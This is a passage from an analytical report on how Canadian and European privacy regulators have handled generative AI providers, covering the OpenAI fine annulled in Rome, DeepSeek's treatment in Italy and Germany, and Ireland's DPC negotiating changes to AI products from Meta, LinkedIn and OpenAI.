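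The Canadian regulators wrote one 128-page report on seven legal issues, including consent, accuracy and how long OpenAI kept data, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). They concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law when it first developed ChatGPT. Each office still applied its own statute, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* deals separately with the differences between jurisdictions and the outcomes in each.

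The Canadian offices got further than the European taskforce because they investigated together and reached a finding, instead of exchanging information about separate cases. Four offices can also agree more easily than thirty. Article 62 of the GDPR allows joint investigations in Europe too, but the ChatGPT taskforce did not conduct one.

The Canadian investigation took 37 months, however, and OpenAI had replaced the models it examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by the time the report appeared. The commissioners made recommendations, and OpenAI had by then taken steps to protect Canadians' data better, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026). The report is probably most useful as a precedent, because it shows other developers that four regulators considered the original training unlawful. Europe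 has had no comparable decision in force since the annulment in Rome.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek's free chatbot became popular worldwide in the last week of January 2025. The Garante sent the company questions on 28 January. Reuters reported that the app was missing from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy the next day, although it was still available in other EU countries and in Britain. The Irish DPC had also asked DeepSeek for information, according to Pollina's *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. The DPC had no special role in the case because DeepSeek had no Irish establishment.

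DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this argument in its order of 30 January (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). Its staff had found that the website still worked from Italy and that registered users could still log in. DeepSeek was therefore offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply.

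The order required DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and the Garante announced it in a press release titled "Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek". Among other things, the Garante found that DeepSeek had no EU representative, published its privacy policy only in English, and stored users' data in China without the required security. The procedure took two days, much less time than in OpenAI's case.

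The Garante had not blocked DeepSeek. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that months later, people in Italy could still reach the website, and anyone who already had the app could use it. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers to point out the violation, but it could not require them to cut off access. Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law. The association offered to talk but blocked nothing, and the three biggest providers, TIM, WindTre and Fastweb, were not members. The Garante told Longo that if it could not block an illegal service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures", and it considered asking parliament for a new law.

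DeepSeek was still in Italy in 2026. In June 2025 the Italian Competition Authority, which also protects consumers, had opened its own investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek hired lawyers, submitted three sets of proposals and agreed to create its first version for a single country, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). It promised warnings and terms in Italian for anyone who connected from Italy or wrote in Italian, and it promised to try to reduce the errors themselves. It risked a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to make these changes within 120 days.

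In January 2026 a journalist found that the Italian version of the site already carried a longer warning than the English one. On 30 April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed this case and two similar ones, against Mistral and NOVA AI, without finding an infringement. All three companies had added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows.

The Garante had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, while another Italian authority negotiated the text that Italians would see when they used the chatbot. DeepSeek probably missed out on many new users after losing the app stores, but its website remained open to Italians and improved for them. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstated what the Garante achieved when it described DeepSeek in March 2026 as "effectively excluded from the Italian market".

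DeepSeek may have treated the two authorities differently because one's demands were easier to meet. Adding a warning to a web page is easy, but to satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to change where and how it stores data, accept that European law applies to it, and explain its legal grounds for each use of data.

### Germany's attempt through the app stores

In Germany, the Berlin authority tried to act against DeepSeek through companies it could reach. On 6 May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal requirements for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA.

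Apple and Google run their European stores through subsidiaries in the EU, so they are much easier to pursue than a company in Hangzhou. But Article 16 only lets people and organisations notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice but makes its own decision. The Berlin authority was therefore using a complaints procedure open to the public, which gave it no power to order removal.

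The legal basis was also open to doubt. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the Article 16 route shaky and argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers abroad does not apply to the case. The EDPB's guidelines partly support the second point, because they define a transfer as one organisation passing data to another, and a German who types into DeepSeek's app sends the data to the company directly. The Garante had avoided this problem by treating storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The two authorities therefore objected to the same practice under different articles, and they had no procedure for settling which was right.

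Google refused the request, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). Even if both stores had agreed, Germans could still have used the website, as Italians did.

The DSA might give regulators stronger direct powers over DeepSeek. Italy's communications regulator, Agcom, considers the chatbot a search engine under that law, but the Competition Authority said this needed further clarification.

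Governments have found it easier to keep DeepSeek off their own computers. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including outside services built with them, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agency can carry out such an order without DeepSeek's cooperation, although it is difficult to find every outside service that uses one of the company's models. The order does not affect private use.

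### Why OpenAI complied and Clearview did not

The Garante fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, more than it later fined OpenAI. Clearview had paid none of its European fines by April 2025, whereas OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the Garante's 2023 order, long before anyone fined it. The size of the penalty clearly mattered less than what the company stood to lose. Neither company had an EU office at the time, but OpenAI wanted Italian users and probably also wanted to avoid similar orders in larger countries.

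Clearview, which has no European customers to lose, has contested whether European-style data protection law applies to it. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that British law did cover the company and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. After more than three years of litigation, the Commissioner had not collected any of the fine.

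DeepSeek wanted European users enough to translate its warnings, but not enough to meet the demands of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante had no assets to seize and no legal power to block the service. A country can partly fix this by letting its data protection authority order internet providers to block a service. Italy already allows such orders against pirated football streams. A block would keep most people off the service, though some would get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the country they are connecting from.

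It would do less to change the product. OpenAI complied in 2023, when it had to add only a few forms, a new privacy notice and an age gate. No authority in these cases required a provider to retrain its model to stay in one country. A provider told to do so might prefer to leave, especially if the country is small, and people elsewhere would keep using the same model.

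## How opening a European subsidiary moves a case to another regulator

Italy could act against ChatGPT on its own in 2023 because OpenAI had no office in the EU. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment and became its lead authority. Italy's regulator, the Garante, still fined OpenAI €15 million more than eight months later. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because the case should by then have been with the Irish regulator. If other courts follow this ruling, a foreign AI company under investigation in Europe can change its regulator while the case is still open by opening a subsidiary in another EU country.

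### What counts as a main establishment

If a company has establishments in several EU countries, its main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. But if another of its EU establishments decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to have those decisions carried out, that establishment is the main one. For example, a company with its European head office in Paris would have its main establishment in Madrid if the Madrid office made these decisions and could have them carried out.

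In October 2023 the French authority asked the EDPB whether a company's European head office counts as its main establishment even if it doesn't decide how the company uses personal data. The board answered in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller*, adopted on 13 February 2024, that a head office counts only if it makes those decisions and can have them carried out. If people outside the EU make them, the company has no main establishment for that use of data, and every national authority keeps its own power to act.

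The board relied partly on the drafting history of the text. The European Commission originally proposed that a company could have a main establishment even if it made none of these decisions in the EU, but lawmakers deleted that part. The board also argued that a lead authority should be close to the people who can answer its questions and change what the company does. The company has to prove where it makes its decisions, for example with internal records of how it uses data, and the authorities may reject its claim.

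The EDPB's opinion would be a serious obstacle for an American AI company that has establishments in several EU countries but decides at its US headquarters what data to train on. The opinion expressly does not address companies with a single EU establishment, which also get a lead authority under Article 56 of the GDPR.

The court in Rome treated OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as a single establishment. It relied on the DPC's recognition, which came two days after the opinion, and did not examine whether anyone in Dublin decided how OpenAI trained its models. A company with one EU office may therefore get a lead authority more easily than a company with two. This difference is hard to justify, because an office that makes no decisions is no more useful to an investigator when it is the company's only one in the EU.

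### When a pending case moves

The GDPR has no rule for a company that opens or moves its establishment during a case. In April 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested that this could happen when the authority receives a complaint or starts looking into the matter, when it opens an investigation and contacts the company, when it starts the formal procedure for a decision, or when it issues the decision.

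According to the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), if a company gains its first EU establishment before an authority has reached a final decision, every pending national case passes to the authority of the country where the company has set up. That authority becomes the lead authority and continues the case under the usual one-stop-shop procedure.

The original authority keeps some influence after the case moves. Its earlier measures remain valid, and the new lead authority can use its evidence. The original authority can also object to the lead authority's draft decision or take part in a joint investigation.

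The EDPB thought this rule would make decisions easier to enforce, because the company has an office in the new lead authority's territory. The date of a final decision is also easy to establish, which reduces the risk that two authorities claim the lead or that none does.

The board warned that companies might abuse the rule through forum shopping and forum "hopping", so it requires a company to prove that its establishment is real and has a lasting purpose. This should stop a company from simply registering an unstaffed address in Dublin. It does much less to stop a company from opening a real office at a convenient time, because the test does not consider timing.

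### How the rule applied to OpenAI

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT without an EU establishment |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of proceedings that could lead to a fine |
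| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the Irish establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the fine |

Italy would have kept the case under any of the earlier cut-offs the French and Swedish authorities had suggested. The Garante started looking into ChatGPT in March 2023, sent OpenAI its first questions on 4 April and began formal proceedings 20 days before the Irish recognition. The case moved to Dublin only because the EDPB had chosen the final decision as the cut-off.

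Incorporating the subsidiary was not enough to move the case. The Irish company did not become the provider of ChatGPT to European users, or responsible for their data, until the DPC recognised it almost eleven months later.

OpenAI had treated Ireland's DPC as its regulator well before that. Garante Privacy recounts that OpenAI reported the March 2023 bug to the DPC on 23 March, a day before the Irish subsidiary legally existed. OpenAI explained that it had been working on the subsidiary before the bug occurred and expected the DPC to pass the report on. The Garante replied that a company without an EU establishment must notify the authority of every country whose residents are affected. The bug had potentially exposed the data of 440 users in Italy, so OpenAI should have told the Garante directly.

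### Finished and continuing breaches

The Garante knew about the 2019 opinion and the DPC's new role when it fined OpenAI. It argued that a case moves only if the breach is continuing when the company sets up its European establishment, and that the authority competent at the time of the breach can still punish one that has already ended.

The Garante divided its case against OpenAI accordingly. OpenAI had missed the 23 March 2023 deadline for reporting the bug, so the Garante regarded that breach as finished. It also held that OpenAI had failed to identify a legal ground for training before it released ChatGPT, and that this breach was complete on the day of release. But it left Ireland to decide whether the ground OpenAI later chose, its "legitimate interest", was good enough, because OpenAI was still relying on it. The fine also covered poor privacy information, the lack of age checks,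 and the information campaign that OpenAI had run without the Garante's agreement.

A missed deadline is easy to classify, but the lack of age checks is harder. That breach continued for months until OpenAI added an age gate in April 2023, so it had ended by the time Ireland's regulator took the lead. OpenAI argued in court that, even by the Garante's own account, the breaches were continuing ones that the Irish regulator should handle.

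### The argument of the Court of Rome

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), or Court of Rome, annulled the whole fine. Its argument can be set out as follows:

1. OpenAI's use of personal data for ChatGPT was cross-border.
2. In cross-border cases, the authority of the company's main or single EU establishment takes the lead.
3. If a company gains such an establishment during a case, the case passes to that authority unless there is already a final decision.
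4. OpenAI gained a single establishment in Ireland on 15 February 2024.
5. The Garante reached its final decision only on 2 November 2024.
6. Therefore, the Garante had lost its competence before it imposed the fine.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the court took from the EDPB's 2019 opinion. The court acknowledged that the opinion was not legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR. If the premise covers only continuing breaches, as the Garante maintained, the conclusion doesn't follow for breaches that had already ended.

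The court found no legal basis for this limit. The Garante had relied on a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The EDPB was describing the usual case, since a company is more likely to move during a long breach.

The judge also thought the distinction would make the law uncertain, because lawyers often disagree about whether a breach has ended. A court has to settle competence before the merits, but under the Garante's approach it would first have to examine the breach to find out who could judge it. The distinction could also split one investigation between two authorities, as it had here.

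The Garante argued that an offence is subject to the law in force when it was committed. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law. It added that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland after February 2024. None of the GDPR's exceptions applied, since the case was not purely Italian, the fine was not an urgent temporary measure, and the DPC had not declined to act.

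The argument from the word "mainly" is weak. In the same paragraph, the EDPB explained that a breach must last "over a certain period of time" for the establishment to change during it, which fits the Garante's reading about equally well. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce also seems to have had continuing breaches in mind. As Cross-Border Data Forum points out, a footnote in the taskforce's May 2024 report stated that pending cases about continuing breaches should go to the lead authority. The taskforce would have had little need for this qualification if every pending case had to move.

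The argument from legal certainty is much better. Under the Garante's approach, Italy could judge whether OpenAI had chosen a legal ground in time, but only Ireland could judge whether the ground was valid. A company could reasonably complain that it can't tell in advance which regulator will decide which issue.

The first premise is also open to question. The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which the judgment quotes, requires the processing to take place in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. If its early use of data was not cross-border, Article 56 never covered it and Italy kept its ordinary competence under Article 55. But the Garante had undermined this argument in its own decision by calling the processing cross-border because it could affect people in several countries.

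The court accepted one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, the one on competence, and did not examine the other nine. It therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully, whether the €15 million fine was too high, or when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI had argued that the GDPR applied only once Europeans discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service, whereas the Garante held that OpenAI was offering the service to them from the day of release.

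### Can any authority still judge the launch?

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, object in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may leave no regulator in charge. They argue the court showed that Italy had lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority gets its competence from the establishment, so its power over conduct that ended before the establishment existed is doubtful.

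The court seems to have assumed that Ireland has this power, since it held that the Garante should have transferred the proceedings there immediately. The 2019 opinion also provides that a transferred case "will continue" before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority had to drop most of it. But an Italian judge can't settle what an Irish authority may do. If the DPC fined OpenAI over the launch, OpenAI could argue in an Irish court that the DPC lacked competence, though this would be hard to reconcile with its argument in Rome that only the DPC could decide.

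Christakis and Monga slightly overstate the point when they write that Ireland "had no connection to the conduct when it happened". The DPC was then competent in Ireland, as every other national authority was in its own country. It could presumably still judge what OpenAI did with the data of people in Ireland. The doubt is whether it could do the same for people in the rest of Europe, where almost all Europeans live.

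Suppose an American company with no EU office releases a chatbot, and twelve national authorities investigate it. The French authority plans to fine the company on 1 October, but on 1 September the company gains recognition for a new subsidiary in the Netherlands. Under the Rome ruling, France and the other countries lose their cases, including those about breaches that ended a year earlier. The Dutch authority must then prepare a draft decision and let the others object. If Christakis and Monga are right, it can pursue only the breaches that were still going on in September, so the company might escape punishment if it had corrected its product in August.

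Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities are investigating without a lead authority. If DeepSeek opened a genuine European office a month before the first fine, it would halt all of these cases.

Judging by the time OpenAI needed, a company could not arrange all this in a month. But it can start preparing when the first authority sends it questions, and investigations are slow. The Garante took 19 months from its emergency order to its fine, and would have had to finish in less than eleven to keep the case.

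An authority that learns of a planned subsidiary therefore has good reason to hurry. It could also decide the simplest breach first, as a separate case. The Garante might have ruled on the unreported bug in 2023, when nobody could have argued that the case belonged to Ireland. The fine would have been smaller, but a court would have had to consider whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The case for the ruling

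The best defence of the ruling is that a company should know who its regulator is, and that one authority should decide a case that concerns all of Europe. Under the Garante's approach, 30 authorities could each have punished OpenAI for launching ChatGPT, even after the company gained a lead authority. The Garante accepted that more than one authority might be competent and thought the duty to keep fines proportionate was enough protection, but no single authority would have been responsible for the total fines.

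Many investigations at once also burden the provider. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the beginning of 2023 and had to answer many authorities in a very short time. OpenAI deserves only limited sympathy, since it chose to release its product everywhere at once, but the burden could be serious for a small provider.

People in Europe might also benefit from a single decision. The Garante could judge ChatGPT only for Italy, whereas an Irish decision would apply across the EU once every concerned authority had seen the draft.

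All these advantages depend on the lead authority being able to decide the case. The EDPB adopted its rule partly to avoid a situation in which no authority considers itself the lead. If Ireland can't judge the launch, the ruling has produced a similar result by applying that rule. The EU's Court of Justice could fix this by holding that a lead authority takes over the whole case, including breaches that ended before the company had an establishment. This would keep a single decision-maker and a clear cut-off date, and the company could no longer escape by moving.

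An Italian court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), Christakis and Monga consider the law unsettled enough to justify a referral. The ruling came from a single judge at first instance, and the Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation.

There is no sign that it has done so. In March the Garante said it could not decide on an appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment on 21 November 2026 and listed neither an appeal nor a referral, although it could have missed a recent filing.

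As of June 2026, Ireland had not issued a decision either, so the transfer had produced none for the people whose data OpenAI used in 2022. PPC Land still described the annulled fine that month as the only final decision on the launch of a generative AI product. By then, the DPC had had more than two years to work on the continuing breaches that the Garante referred to it. It may be investigating without having announced anything.

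### Was it forum shopping?

OpenAI could have set up its subsidiary in any EU country and chose Ireland. It is harder to establish whether it did so because of the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), and whether the choice changed the outcome.

The fine was overturned only because OpenAI had gained a European establishment by opening a subsidiary. The subsidiary's location mattered less than critics suggest, because the Garante would also have lost the case if OpenAI had opened its office in Madrid or Berlin. Choosing Dublin will have made a difference only if the DPC treats OpenAI more leniently or more slowly than another authority would have. The DPC has not yet issued a decision from which to judge its leniency, but the delay is already considerable.

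There is little evidence about OpenAI's motives. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the judge made no finding on intent. OpenAI incorporated the subsidiary six days before the Garante's emergency order, so that order can't have prompted it. If OpenAI's account is right, it had also planned the subsidiary before the bug occurred.

OpenAI was certainly thinking about European data protection law at the time. Its outside lawyers had begun work on the GDPR paperwork for ChatGPT on 11 January 2023, and it sent its report of the bug directly to the Irish regulator. It evidently understood that an Irish subsidiary would put it under that regulator, but this does not establish that it wanted the subsidiary for that reason.

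Companies also have commercial reasons to choose Ireland. PPC Land attributes the concentration of American technology companies there mainly to corporate tax. Ireland and Malta are also the only EU countries where English is an official language. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple already have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a newcomer can hire people who have done the same work, including lawyers who know the DPC. An American AI company might well choose Dublin for these reasons even if the DPC were the strictest authority in Europe.

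The DPC's record would not obviously attract a company looking for leniency. It fined Instagram €405 million in 2022, and by July 2024 its fines totalled about €2.8 billion, more than those of any other authority in the EU. Critics reply that other authorities forced it to raise some of these fines and that companies have paid very little of the total. They also object to the appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had worked at Meta for nearly eight years, as one of Ireland's data protection commissioners. She was appointed in September 2025, however, long after OpenAI had chosen Ireland.

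Tax, language and a possibly slow regulator are all reasons to choose Dublin, so the choice alone can't show which of them mattered. An internal document comparing regulators would be much better evidence, as would a company's move from one EU country to another in the middle of a case. The judgment mentions nothing of this kind about OpenAI. The accusation of forum shopping is therefore unproven, although OpenAI benefited from its move as much as a forum shopper would have.

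The EDPB says that the GDPR does not permit forum shopping. In practice, this rule prevents a company from naming an office that makes no decisions as its main establishment. A company can still move its decision-makers to the country whose regulator it prefers, and its office there would qualify as its main establishment.

Even without forum shopping, the lead authority has a weak incentive to investigate. The Irish state pays for the DPC's investigations, but when the DPC makes a company protect everyone's data, about 99% of the people who benefit live in other EU countries, because Ireland has only about 5.4 million of the EU's roughly 450 million residents.

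Suppose an investigation costs €6 million and is worth €1 to each EU resident. It is then worth €450 million to the EU, or 75 times its cost. But people in Ireland receive only €5.4 million of that, so an Irish government that considered only its own residents would not pay for it. The government may also fear losing jobs and tax revenue that the company under investigation brings to Ireland. Fines give it a reason to investigate, because the Irish state receives them if they survive the appeals.

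According to industry figures cited by PPC Land, the DPC has about 175 staff, or one for every 31,000 people in Ireland but only one for every 2.6 million in the EU. People contacted it 60% more often in early 2026 than in 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026).

The other authorities can object to a weak Irish draft decision, but their objections can't replace an investigation that the DPC has not carried out. These authorities could share the work by lending the DPC staff for a joint investigation. In OpenAI's case, the Garante has already done much of the investigating, and the DPC may use its evidence.

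## How Ireland's regulator negotiates changes to AI products

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had published no decision about ChatGPT's launch by mid-2026, but it regularly talks to OpenAI and other AI companies as part of what it calls supervision. A company tells the DPC about a product it plans to launch in Europe, the DPC raises concerns, and the company often changes something before the launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this process as voluntary and separate from complaints and formal inquiries. The DPC compares it to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision.

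### From first briefing to launch

In February 2025 OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. The DPC read OpenAI's data protection impact assessment, a document describing the risks of a planned use of data. It also asked for a technical demonstration of the agent's safeguards. It then asked OpenAI to explain the product better. OpenAI rewrote a help page, added notices telling users to monitor the agent, and launched the agent in the EU in July.

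The demonstration was closer to a safety check than most data protection work is. But the example changes in the DPC's annual report for 2025 all concern the information users get, not how the agent behaves.

The annual report describes several other cases of this kind.

| Product | Company told the DPC | Main changes | Start in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, AI training on public posts | March 2024 | Easier objection form, longer notice, filters on the data | May 2025 |
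| Meta, facial recognition to catch scam advertisements | September 2024 | Clearer notices about which photos Meta uses and how long it keeps them | March 2025 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | Clearer help page and notices in the app | July 2025 |
| LinkedIn, AI training on members' data | March 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, better exclusion of under-18s, filters for sensitive content | November 2025 (planned date) |
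| Etsy, customer support chatbot | March 2025 | Link to privacy information, stated retention periods | September 2025 |

The LinkedIn case is the best argument for acting early. LinkedIn agreed to exclude some of the data it had planned to train on, including potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, such as trade union content. A company can do this before training by removing files from a dataset, but afterwards it might have to retrain the model, which no authority required OpenAI or DeepSeek to do.

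The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek, although the DPC was not the lead authority for DeepSeek. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies, and 79% of those AI contacts concern generative AI.

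Most of the AI cases ended in recommendations. Transparency, meaning how well a company explains its use of data, came up in 72% of the outcomes (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies believed they had good reasons to say little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC also secured changes to companies' legal grounds for using data, the amount they collected, and their protection of children.

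These figures measure activity. They don't show how often companies followed the recommendations, or what the products would have looked like without them.

Companies don't always come forward on their own. The DPC started 200 of its 352 contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025, and the companies started the rest. It had a budget of €29 million and, at the end of that year, 295 staff for all its work, more than the 175 in the industry figures that PPC Land cited.

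### Meta's pause in 2024

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. It would use content from everyone who did not object by 26 June, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. The DPC raised concerns and asked Meta to pause. Meta agreed in June, before the deadline.

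Meta also faced pressure from outside the DPC. The Hamburg authority supported the DPC's intervention, and noyb had complained to authorities in 11 countries in early June. Meta may have expected trouble from several of them if it went ahead. Still, the DPC stopped the training without issuing an order and before Meta had used the data, whereas Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT only after its release.

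In September 2024, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general rather than opening a formal inquiry into Meta's plan. Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any authority request an opinion on a question that affects several countries. The DPC wanted all the authorities to apply the same rules, and it was dealing with many complaints about AI. According to the DPC, one of its commissioners, Dale Sunderland, said the opinion would help it work with companies before they launched new models in the EU.

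### What Opinion 28/2024 settled

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, about three months after the request. The opinion addressed three questions, the first being whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it doesn't, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The EDPB rejected the view, favored by some developers, that every model is anonymous because it stores numbers instead of text. A model is anonymous only if anyone using it is very unlikely to be able to identify the people in the training data or extract their data by asking it questions. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) notes that national authorities must judge this case by case.

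The EDPB also confirmed that a company may be able to train a model without asking for consent if it has a "legitimate interest". The company has to pass a three-step test:

1. It must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it fails if it could do as well with less.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own interest.

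The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Authorities should consider whether the data were public, where the company got them, and what relationship it has with the person. These criteria conflict for a public holiday photo posted on Facebook in 2012. The user knew that strangers could see the photo and had an account with Meta, but could hardly have expected Meta to train a language model on it.

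The last question was what happens if a developer trains a model unlawfully. Authorities can impose measures such as fines, temporary limits and the erasure of unlawfully used data. But if the developer then makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not make it unlawful to use, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The developer could therefore keep a model it trained unlawfully, although it could still be fined for the training.

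The EDPB's opinion expressly excluded several topics, according to A&O Shearman, and two of them mattered a great deal for Meta. The first was special category data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. People often reveal such information on Facebook, and the GDPR forbids its use unless an exception applies. A legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The second was whether a company may reuse data for a new purpose. Meta's users had posted their photos on a social network, and AI training is arguably a very different use.

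WSGR Data Advisor notes that the EDPB also gave examples of safeguards but did not require any of them. The EDPB therefore explained how authorities should assess Meta's plan without ruling on whether it was lawful. The opinion still has some force because, under Article 65, if one authority does not follow such an opinion, others can ask the EDPB for a binding decision.

### How Meta's training resumed

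Meta sent the DPC new documents in February 2025 and proposed to start training on 27 May. The DPC asked the other authorities for feedback and then made recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), issued six days before the start date, lists the changes that Meta made:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time to respond.
- It simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps and in every European country.
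- It explained how users could make all their past posts private, which would keep them out of the training data.
- It improved its filters on the training data and the model's output, and its methods for removing identifying details.
- It updated its risk assessments.

Training began 11 months after the original deadline for objections, and Meta still used the public posts of everyone who did not object. Many people ignore notifications, so whether Meta asks for consent or offers an objection form probably determines most of what goes into the model.

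In April the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities warned users about Meta's plans, according to Euronews (2025), and Hamburg later began its own urgency proceedings. In May noyb demanded that Meta stop and threatened to sue, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. The consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, after accepting in a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest.

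Some readers took the DPC's May statement for permission. Agence Europe titled its report *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*. The DPC later wrote in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, a warning the May statement had not included. By November 2025 the DPC had become more careful. Its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) said that the DPC had not approved LinkedIn's plans either, but that LinkedIn's changes made further intervention unnecessary "at present".

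Meta and LinkedIn can train their models, but the DPC can still decide years later that they broke the law. By then, the companies may have built several generations of models with the data.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked. In May 2025 the DPC expected this report in October, but in its annual report for 2025 it described Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run with European data, so the deadline was evidently postponed. The DPC received a similar report on Meta's facial recognition tool in August 2025 and shared it with the other authorities. LinkedIn had five months from the start of training to submit its report, so its deadline was about April 2026.

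### AI agents and private messages

An AI agent connected to someone's email can read messages from that person's friends, doctors and colleagues, who have usually not agreed to this and may not know the agent exists. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but had committed not to after talks with the DPC "in recent weeks" (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026).

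The companies gave up an entire source of training data, which is a much bigger concession than a better objection form. They did so within weeks, while a formal inquiry would have taken years. The DPC also said that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR, whereas it had avoided any such judgment about public posts on Facebook and LinkedIn. Another company planning to train on private communications now knows what to expect from the DPC, although a public statement does not bind a court or another authority.

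The commitments cover only training. An agent may still read a user's messages to carry out a task, and the DPC has not yet said publicly how far this is lawful when the messages contain other people's data.

The DPC is also still discussing special category data, among other issues, even though several companies have committed not to train on it. An agent might come across such data in a health app, for example. The EDPB left the subject out of its opinion two years earlier, so companies still lack common European guidance on training AI with this data.

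Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* noted that the DPC did not name the companies. People therefore can't tell whether the maker of the agent they use has made a commitment. The talks involved companies for which the DPC is the lead authority, so a provider based elsewhere in the EU may have promised nothing.

### Formal inquiries

If a company refuses to change its plans, the DPC can open a statutory inquiry, which may end in an order or a fine. It opened only three inquiries in 2025. At the end of that year it had 87 open, 53 of them cross-border, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* by McGinley, Brennan and colleagues.

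One of the three, opened in April 2025, concerns whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. The DPC had already taken X to court over this practice in 2024. It is now examining X's legal basis for using the posts, whether X could reuse them for this purpose, and what X told its users. The DPC left largely the same questions undecided for Meta and LinkedIn, so a decision could affect them as well. X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025, but the DPC was still gathering information. In 2026 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into the sexualised images that Grok produced.

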